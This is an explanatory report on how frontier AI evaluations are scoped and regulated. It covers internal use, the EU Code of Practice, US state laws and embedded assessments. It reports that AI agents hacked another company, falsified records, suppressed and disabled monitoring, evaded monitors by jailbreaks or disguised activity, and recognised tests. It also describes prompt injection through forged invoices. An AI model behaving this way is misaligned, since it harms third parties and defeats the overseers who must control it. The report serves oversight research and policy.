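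The developers made both claims about their own products. Neither gives much reason to think internal use is safe, because staff may work with the same reduced safeguards that the testers had.

### The case for using models before they are fully tested

To evaluate a model fully, a developer has to use it, learn how to get good work out of it and see where it fails. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and its experience with its long-running model is good evidence for this. Limited use by staff revealed failures that the tests had missed, and OpenAI could withdraw the model and write better tests before anyone outside the company had access.

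Safety researchers also need the newest models. They can't study how a model deceives its monitors, or whether a new training method prevents this, if they have only last year's version. Strong models can also help with defence. OpenAI used its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems after the break-in, and it expects models to do most security work soon. If developers banned all internal use until testing was complete, attackers might get equally capable models from elsewhere before defenders had learned to use theirs.

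METR's position is compatible with this, since it asked for tests before widespread internal use, not before any use. The three-stage process OpenAI announced in November also puts a safety review before internal deployment. So the disagreement is mostly about how much testing has to come first and how limited early use has to be.

Calling early use "limited" in a safety report can be misleading. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, but they could start thousands of agents, and those agents could reach a service that the rest of the research environment also used. A limit on early use has to cover how many copies are running and what they can reach, as well as how many employees have access.

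## What the law requires, and what regulators can conclude

Most legal duties to test a frontier model begin when its developer puts it on the market, so they do not cover much of the internal use before release. They also weaken once another firm builds the model into a product. The European Union has the most detailed rules, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that rely more on developers' own published policies.

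### The EU's code for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this currently means models trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

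The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) provides that detail in a chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

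Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the law, according to the Code's own wording. CSET describes the benefit of signing more strongly, as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a signatory complies.

The chapter covers models and not the systems that people build from them, but several provisions require developers to think about those systems:

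| Provision | What it asks of the developer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recital (b) | To consider the products, software and computing power that will foreseeably surround the model | Which products count as foreseeable |
| Measure 1.2 | To run lighter tests at set points in the model's life, and a full assessment before release | Where to set those points |
| Appendix 3.2 | To match the elicitation of likely attackers, and the scaffolds and tools of expected products | Products the developer doesn't know about |
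| Measure 7.3 | To explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into systems | Whether anyone outside the regulator sees them |
| Measure 7.6 | To update its report when something materially undermines the case for release | Changes the developer never learns of |

Appendix 3.2 is the most demanding of these. If a developer knows that customers run similar models in a particular kind of agent, and can't rule out the same use of its new model, it has to test with equivalent tools or scaffolding. A developer that tests with a weak harness could therefore fall short of its commitments as well as get a misleading score. The appendix also gives fine-tuning as an example of elicitation but doesn't always require it.

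The Code also normally counts every version that contributes to a risk as part of "the model". That includes the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. OpenAI's practice of using an ordinary model's results for its Pro version is hard to reconcile with this unless the ordinary model is a good proxy.

The Code also gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing time for most systemic risks and test methods, including for outside evaluators. SecureBio had four business days with Astra. That doesn't prove a breach, because the 20-day figure is an example and a team reusing familiar tests may need less time. But OpenAI has signed the Code, so the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, could reasonably ask why four days was enough.

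The developer reports the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must describe the versions on offer and how their safeguards differ, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Under Measure 7.2, it must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for release would no longer hold. That list would be useful to a firm planning to build on the model.

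The firm may never see the full report. Developers publish only a summary with sensitive material removed, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises the chapter for this limited disclosure. The AI Office doesn't have to approve a model before it goes on sale, but it gets the full report by then, or up to 15 business days later if it accepts an interim version.

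Measure 7.6 is broader than Google DeepMind's own rule on updates, which depends on whether the model itself has improved. The Code also lists new tools, more computing power and new integrations as possible reasons to update a report. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. These requirements apply only to material changes, and the developer is the first to judge which changes are material.

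### The exemption for similar models

A developer can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The comparison works risk by risk, so a model might qualify for biology but not for hacking. It also applies only to single versions, so a comparison with a chat version doesn't automatically cover an agent.

The new model has to meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that doesn't materially raise the risk. And the developer must know of no difference in the new model's abilities, tools, safeguards or other features that could materially increase the risk.

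If the model qualifies for the exemption, the developer can skip outside evaluation of that risk before release. It also doesn't have to offer outside evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also stop the six-monthly updates. It must still file a Model Report and explain why the exemption applies.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is a useful example, even if it was too small for these rules to cover. Even its fine-tuned versions scored about the same as o3 or lower, so it might have qualified for the exemption on scores alone. But OpenAI released its weights, and the Code lists both how a model is released and how easily its guardrails can be removed as sources of risk, so the third condition should have ruled out the exemption for misuse.

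This condition protects against a misleading benchmark score only if the developer knows about the difference. A developer that has never tested its fine-tuning service may not know of any problem with it. The Code calls for a wide safety margin where information is missing, but a deployment pathway can look safe only because nobody has tested it.

A developer can use a model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 as a reference to justify lighter treatment of a newer one. The older model need not have gone through the full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so a model can serve as a reference before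 it has to meet the rules itself. This probably matters little for the strongest models of 2026, which are well ahead of anything from early 2025, but it matters more for the smaller and cheaper models that many companies build on.

It's unclear whether an exempted model can serve as the reference model for the next one. A newer reference model must have completed the full assessment. An exempted model arguably meets this requirement, since the Code didn't require it to undergo outside tests. But the passage on reference models that lose their status treats those tests as missing parts of the full assessment, which suggests that an exempted model hasn't completed it.

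The stricter reading is better because the Code tells signatories to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing risk. If developers could base one exemption on another, the small gains each one allows could add up. Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one, as Google DeepMind does, would prevent this.

A chain would also be slow to correct. If the first reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference for the second model or complete the work it skipped. A third model that relied on the second might then get another six months.

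### When a modifier becomes a provider

A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model can become its legal provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens, as a rule of thumb, when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. A firm that uses less has no duty to evaluate the model under the rules for providers.

Very few customers will come near it. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

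$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Suppose a firm tunes a model with 100 billion weights on ten million tokens. It uses about $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. If the original model took $10^{25}$, the line is at about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, so the firm could do over half a million times as much tuning before it became the provider.

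Compute is easy to measure, and a clear threshold spares small firms from duties meant for OpenAI or Google. But compute is a poor measure of whether a model still behaves as it did when it was tested. A little fine-tuning can weaken refusals or cause emergent misalignment while using too little compute to cross the threshold.

Firms that build on a model have a right to some information about it. Under the Code's transparency chapter, a developer should provide documentation within 14 days of a request, unless it has a legitimate reason for delay. The standard form covers licensing, technical specifications, approved uses, the software and hardware the model needs, training data and energy use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's list of the form's contents doesn't include safety test results or the configurations tested. A firm could therefore receive everything on the form and still not know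 whether anyone had tested the model with the tools the firm plans to connect.

### Three American states

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before deploying a new or "substantially modified" model, they must also publish a report on its capabilities, limitations and safety assessments, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

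"Substantially modified" clearly covers some retrained models, but it's much less obvious whether it covers a model with the same weights and a new payment tool. The EU's Code does list new tools and new integrations as possible reasons for an update.

California addresses internal use more directly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their own assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This partly meets METR's call, made a year before the law took effect, for policies on unreleased models. But the state may have no independent way to tell what a summary leaves out.

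Illinois goes furthest on audits. Charnock and colleagues note that its law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's main section. Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. The National Law Review lists six main duties for California, and none of them is an outside audit.

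The Illinois audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, while outside evaluators working under the EU's Code test the model itself. A developer whose framework doesn't require testing tuned versions could pass the audit without having tested any. An outside evaluator could discover that the model fails in a way the framework doesn't cover, but might see nothing of how the company uses the model internally.

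New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says California's SB 53 inspired both the New York and Illinois laws. It describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen the evaluators and assessors who would do the checking; without them, the state would mostly be relying on the companies' word.

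### Enforcement up to December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model.

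Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

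Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly within weeks and possibly not until January. The Commission has confirmed only the requests for information. A case could depend on how far the Act covers a developer's own research. The Act exempts some research activities, but Bloomberg's sources think the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

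The answer matters a great deal for internal use. The Code asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant to go on the market. If the exemption covers it, the most detailed testing rules in the world may not apply to models of that kind, even though the incident was the first major test of those rules.

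California acted under different laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both are general laws that a state can use against almost any business.

Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta also claims that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).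 OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and points to the detailed reports it has published. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

SB 53 already sets penalties of up to $1 million for each materially false statement about compliance. If California wins its deception claim, developers may also face legal risk if their general statements about testing mislead the public.

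According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has asked the state to tighten SB 53 by requiring that models be monitored during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another company's security and compromising its confidential data. The request suggests that OpenAI doesn't think the law clearly requires such monitoring now.

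### A lightly tuned model sold as an agent

Suppose a Dutch software firm wants to sell town councils an agent that checks and pays invoices. It picks a frontier model whose developer has signed the Code, and uses the developer's service to fine-tune the model on 20,000 past invoices and emails. It then adds a scaffold and connects the agent to each council's inbox and payment system.

The developer tested the original model before release. Agents that read email and make payments are an obvious use by now, so the developer should have tested a similar agent. But it was testing for systemic risks, which under the Code must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control, large-scale hacking and harmful manipulation. A hidden instruction that makes an agent send €40,000 of one council's money to a fraudster doesn't fall into any of these categories.

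The firm tuned the model with a tiny fraction of the computing that would make the firm the model's provider. It is the provider of the finished system, but most of the AI Act's duties for systems apply only to those the law classes as high-risk. An agent that pays invoices probably isn't high-risk, though one that screened job applicants would be. The duties for high-risk systems don't start until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

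| What could go wrong | Who has to test for it under the AI Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The original model helps somebody make a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack | The developer |
| A typical agent built on the model causes harm on that scale | The developer, if it can foresee such agents |
| Tuning weakens the model's refusals or makes it hostile | The developer, as far as tuned versions add to a systemic risk; nobody has to test this firm's copy |
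| A forged invoice carries hidden instructions | Nobody has to test the firm's agent for this |
| The agent pays the wrong supplier | Nobody |
| A council gives the agent more access than the firm intended | Nobody |

The firm does have to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI. It has good reasons to test its agent anyway, since a council that lost money might sue or cancel its contract. But a firm with good reasons to test may still not know which tests to run, and one that has never heard of prompt injection won't test for it.

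Supervision is similarly split. The AI Office oversees the model, and national authorities oversee most systems that other firms build from it. If the model's developer sold an identical agent, the AI Office would oversee both the model and the agent. When two companies are involved, a fault has more places to enter, but usually no single regulator oversees both.

The gap could grow after the sale. The developer has to update its report before giving its model a new ability that materially changes the risk. But if the Dutch firm rewrites its scaffold so that payments no longer need approval, the Code doesn't require the firm to do anything. The developer would have to reconsider its report only if it had reason to believe the change materially undermined its case for release, and it probably wouldn't hear about the change.

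The result would be similar in California. The developer would publish its report before release. The firm hasn't trained a model with $10^{26}$ operations, so it wouldn't be a frontier developer and SB 53 wouldn't require it to test anything.

### What a clean report supports

If the developer reports that every risk it assessed is acceptable, this is evidence about the versions tested. It is also evidence about other versions, to the extent that the report justifies comparing them with the tested ones. How much more a reader can infer depends on what other information they can see.

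The AI Office is in the best position to draw conclusions, because it gets the developer's assumptions as well as the results and can ask for more samples or test the model itself. It can reasonably conclude that the developer considered particular risks and gave reasons for accepting them. It should be more cautious about concluding that the model is safe in other firms' products, because the developer only has to describe the integrations it knows about.

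If a developer's evaluation leaves out customers who fine-tune the model, its estimate of the remaining risk may look both low and precise, which can mislead even a careful regulator. The regulator cannot find the missing pathway from the numbers, so it would have to compare the report with its own list of the ways people use the model.

Groups including The Future Society and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including evaluation results. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, which helps, but running even a few independent evaluations would take much more work than reading reports.

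A council sees far less. It may find a published summary, or nothing if the exemption for similar models applies. The supplier's brochure might describe the agent as built on a model that follows the EU's Code. A council could easily take this for something like an electrical safety certificate, which covers the finished product, when it would cover only one component, the model, as it was before the supplier altered it.

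Some invented numbers show how little the council learns. Suppose 10% of agents like this have a serious fault. In 3% the fault comes from the original model, and in 7% from the tuning, the tools or the council's own settings. The developer's tests catch 80% of the faults in the model and none of the others, and it doesn't release a model that fails. The chance that an agent has a serious fault, given a clean report, is then

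$$\frac{0.6\% + 7\%}{100\% - 2.4\%} \approx 7.8\%$$

The report lowered the risk from 10% to 7.8%. This drop is useful, but a council that reads "no unacceptable risks" will probably imagine a much larger one. If the supplier tested the finished agent and caught half of the other faults as well, the risk would fall to about 4.4%. The council should ask the supplier which version it tested, with which tools and permissions, and whether it repeated the tests after tuning.

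The Dutch firm may think more testing is wasteful because it knows that a large company with many specialists has already tested the model. The developer, meanwhile, may expect the firm to test its own product. Each can be acting sensibly on what it believes about the other while nobody tests the agent. The firm can rely on the developer for questions it has no means of answering, such as whether the model could help make a pathogen, but not for anything that the firm's own data, tools or instructions could change.

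If the firm suspects that the developer has broken the rules, it can complain to the Commission through a channel for companies that build on others' models. A council that only buys the agent can't use that channel. The general complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Insiders, such as engineers and contractors, can use an anonymous tool, but a council would rarely have the necessary inside knowledge.

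### How far monitoring and incident reports make up for it

Monitoring can catch problems that no test anticipated, and signatories to the Code have to keep monitoring a model for as long as they sell it. A developer has to monitor the model inside its own products. For other firms' products, it can draw on sources such as user feedback, news reports and breaches of its terms. A developer that hosts the model may also see the Dutch firm's requests, but it may not know that a payment was wrong. If the firm uses downloaded weights, the developer won't see the requests.

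The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

This summer's incidents suggest that companies will report what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their break-ins before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Anthropic found its breaches only by searching old records after OpenAI's disclosure, so no reporting deadline had started before then. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, which suggests it didn't think it had a full count.

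California's definition of a reportable incident may leave out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. According to the National Law Review's summary, it covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls. The agents hurt nobody, and there is no sign that anyone accessed a model's weights. The deception clause might apply, since the agents tried to get around checks and falsified some of their records, but the definition might not cover an agent that hacked another company without deceiving its developer. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

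Incident reports work best for sudden harm with an obvious victim. A council would notice a missing €40,000, though it might suspect a clerk's mistake before it suspected the model. It would be much less likely to notice that an agent had slowly begun to favour certain suppliers. Firms that build on a model also have little guidance on what to report. Under the Code, developers must tell these firms about any direct reporting channels, but the Code binds only its signatories, so the Dutch firm doesn't have to report anything under it.

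For some harms, an incident report comes too late to help. Regulators can order a developer to withdraw a hosted model after an incident, which makes later users safer, but they can't recall downloaded weights or undo help the model gave someone working with a pathogen. Monitoring is also less dependable inside the developer, where the model may have access to the systems that monitor it. According to California's complaint, as the Associated Press describes it, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and turned monitoring off.

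## How the scope of evaluations is reviewed

Anyone who reviews a developer's safety results needs to check whether the testers ran the tests properly, whether they tested the right configurations, and whether the tests support the developer's conclusion.

A developer can get one part of an evaluation right and another wrong, whether in running the tests, choosing what they cover, or drawing conclusions from them. OpenAI ran one of Astra's health tests with the wrong configuration. Google's published results for Gemini 1.5 had a gap in coverage, because customers could fine-tune the model and none of the results showed how it behaved without safeguards. With GPT-5 Pro, critics accepted OpenAI's tests of the ordinary model but disputed what OpenAI concluded from them about Pro.

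Outside testing of a finished model mainly helps with the first check. An outside group runs its own tests on the version the developer sends, so it can confirm or contradict the developer's scores. It usually doesn't learn which other versions the developer tested, or how the developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it's very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the test settings.

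### Forms of review, from least access to most

| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | What stays hidden | What it checks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a system card | Published scores and the developer's explanation | Unpublished tests, raw outputs and often the methods | Obvious gaps, such as a product with no results |
| Testing through an interface | The model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning | The model's internal signals; other versions and products | Scores on the version supplied |
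| Testing with fewer safeguards or deeper access | What the model does without refusals or filters, or some of its internal signals | How the company uses the model; often the final set of safeguards | Whether the developer has underestimated the model |
| Reviewing a risk report | The developer's argument and the evidence it chose | Evidence the developer left out; the live systems | Whether the conclusion follows |
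| Embedded assessment | Internal systems, documents and staff | Whatever the agreement excludes | Coverage of internal use |

System cards are public, so a careful reader can notice that a product is missing, as Parv Mahajan and a co-author did with GPT-5.4 Pro. But readers often can't tell what access and resources the testers had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports, published by developers and outside groups from 2023 to early 2025, on how fully they described their evaluations. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the testers evaluated but only 0.35 for describing their access and resources. Thirteen of the 20 scored zero on access. The scores measure only reporting, so an excellent evaluation could score poorly, but a reader who doesn't know whether the testers had the filtered version of a model can't tell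 which configurations the results cover.

Outside groups that test through an interface are usually short of time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Short deadlines reduce coverage. SecureBio, for example, cut the scope of its Astra assessment.

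A developer can give testers deeper access by removing a model's refusals and filters, or by letting them look inside the model. With "grey-box" access, testers see some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With "white-box" access, they can see everything inside the model and fine-tune it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because models increasingly recognise tests. A deceptive model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, and its answers alone may not reveal the deception.

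More access to one version of a model doesn't necessarily help evaluators assess another. UK AISI had access to a GPT-5.5 checkpoint that refused requests less often, but still couldn't check the final safeguards. Deeper access also carries a risk, because internal signals can reveal a model's size and design to a competitor.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that the depth of access should depend on the model. Interface testing might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a large jump in capability, and white-box access for cases where the release decision depends on the result. This is a sensible way to ration access, but, as under some developers' rules on re-testing, a new email tool could count as a minor update and get the lightest review.

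A reviewer of a risk report can look at the developer's whole argument. The closest published example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, although METR wrote it and covered several developers. METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments. Test scores would not have shown this variation, which matters because an agent that obtained spare computing power could keep running without anyone knowing. But a reviewer who sees only documents has to trust that they describe the real systems. By working inside Anthropic, METR found a flaw in the company's monitoring that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

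### The first embedded assessments

That visit, in March 2026, was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several ways for an agent to escape notice. The monitoring missed some kinds of agent activity, and an agent could make its work look as if it came from a source that Anthropic was less likely to monitor. Basic jailbreaks reliably got past the monitors, even when the monitors' instructions included a warning about the attack.

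The pilot covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring. METR's account also doesn't mention any check on whether staff dealt with alerts properly. This omission is significant because OpenAI's staff responded to an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and let the test continue.

METR and Redwood Research carried out the second assessment at OpenAI in July and August. They were trying to explain what the agents had done in the Hugging Face attack, not to judge OpenAI's safety practices in general. They planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six. Working there let them ask how OpenAI had compiled its data and get a fuller set of transcripts. But they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The gaps came from restarts and from runs that ended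 early, so the missing activity may not be typical of the rest. AI agents did much of the analysis, but they were often unreliable, and running them cost roughly $400,000.

A third assessment became public in October. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions, and a possible way for Codex agents to act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators weren't free to disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

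Both reviews of monitoring found serious flaws that the developer hadn't known about, although each review had only one or two people and about three weeks. This is good evidence that embedded assessments are worth doing, and it suggests that longer reviews would have found more flaws.

### How GovAI would set them up

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle:

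| Question | Range of options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring, security controls, alignment and other areas | At least those three |
| How do they get information? | Systems, staff and documents | The same access as employees who do similar work, with a reason for every refusal |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
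| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after an event or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all of these beforehand |
| What does the public learn? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
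| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; later, a government body if the others fail to act |

Continuous assessment is the most important of these, because developers frequently change their monitoring and their agents' permissions. A three-week review in March is little help in assessing a system that the developer rebuilt in May. The paper treats periodic reviews as acceptable only as a stopgap.

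Banks and nuclear plants already have inspectors on site, and some of the rules for those inspectors would work well for AI evaluators. For example, certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule could stop an evaluator from taking one developer's secrets straight to a rival. Developers also worry about embarrassing or legally damaging findings. They have some reason to, since a US court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

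The paper goes too far in suggesting, as one remedy, an exit clause that could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. A developer could then wait for the results and leave if they were bad, so the public would read only the favorable assessments.

### Apollo's argument and the Brookings objection

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. It gives three reasons why such testing falls short: some of the worst risks arise during internal use, many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it notices a test. Apollo was already working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion,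 but the first two points are hard to dispute after this summer. Embedded access helps less with the third, because a model may also notice an embedded evaluator's new tests, though an evaluator inside the company can at least read records of the model's ordinary work.

The title of a Brookings (2026) article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, sums up the main objection, which is that an evaluator might have full access and still not produce a reliable result.

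Apollo's own plans at OpenAI show how this could happen. Apollo will assess, among other claims, the claim that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. If a model did this in one session out of 10,000, an evaluator who read 1,000 random sessions would have a 90% chance of finding nothing. The evaluator could then truthfully report that it had full access and found no subversion, which would sound reassuring. For that report to count as evidence, the evaluator also has to say how many sessions it read, how it chose them and how rare a problem it could have missed.

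The objection is a good reason to ask more of embedded assessments, but it doesn't justify dropping them, since an outsider with no access couldn't have read any of the sessions.

### What became of the September promises

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" too.

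Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Accenture's evaluators would observe models during training and speak directly to staff, though the details were "still being worked out" (ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). Anthropic pays for the work but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). NPR found that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, under which it promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies.

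The same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Among other things, they wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, a condition Accenture doesn't appear to meet.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions for things like customer data. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can also say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. METR was then the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. SecureBio,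 in the lowest tier, needs permission to publish its results.

Critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that its need for access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. This pressure is harder to remove than a dependence on fees, because an evaluator can find another funder, while only a model's owner can grant access to it before release.

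On access, then, Anthropic has largely done what it promised, at least for METR. OpenAI has done less. It announced four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026):

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI decides which staff they can freely talk to |
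| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second review, of monitoring, is planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

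Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says its access isn't "employee-like" (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

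Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI controls too much for the assessments to count as independent, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is more positive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, particularly as nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. His view seems fairer, because the assessors will see far more than an outside tester does, but OpenAI hasn't delivered employee-like access.

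The limits on publication may matter more than the missing Slack account. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Transluce can publish results only for released models, so its public report couldn't cover a model that OpenAI never meant to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

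All four assessments are about training and internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions no plans to assess customers' fine-tuned models or other firms' products. Internal use badly needed the attention, but outsiders will still know little about several of the ways customers get the model.

### Audit cards and a sample scope statement

An easier improvement would be to include a record of each evaluation's conditions, which Staufer and colleagues call an audit card. It records who did the evaluation, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. Throughout the card, the evaluators justify their choices and explain their assumptions and limitations. The card can be a section of a system card.

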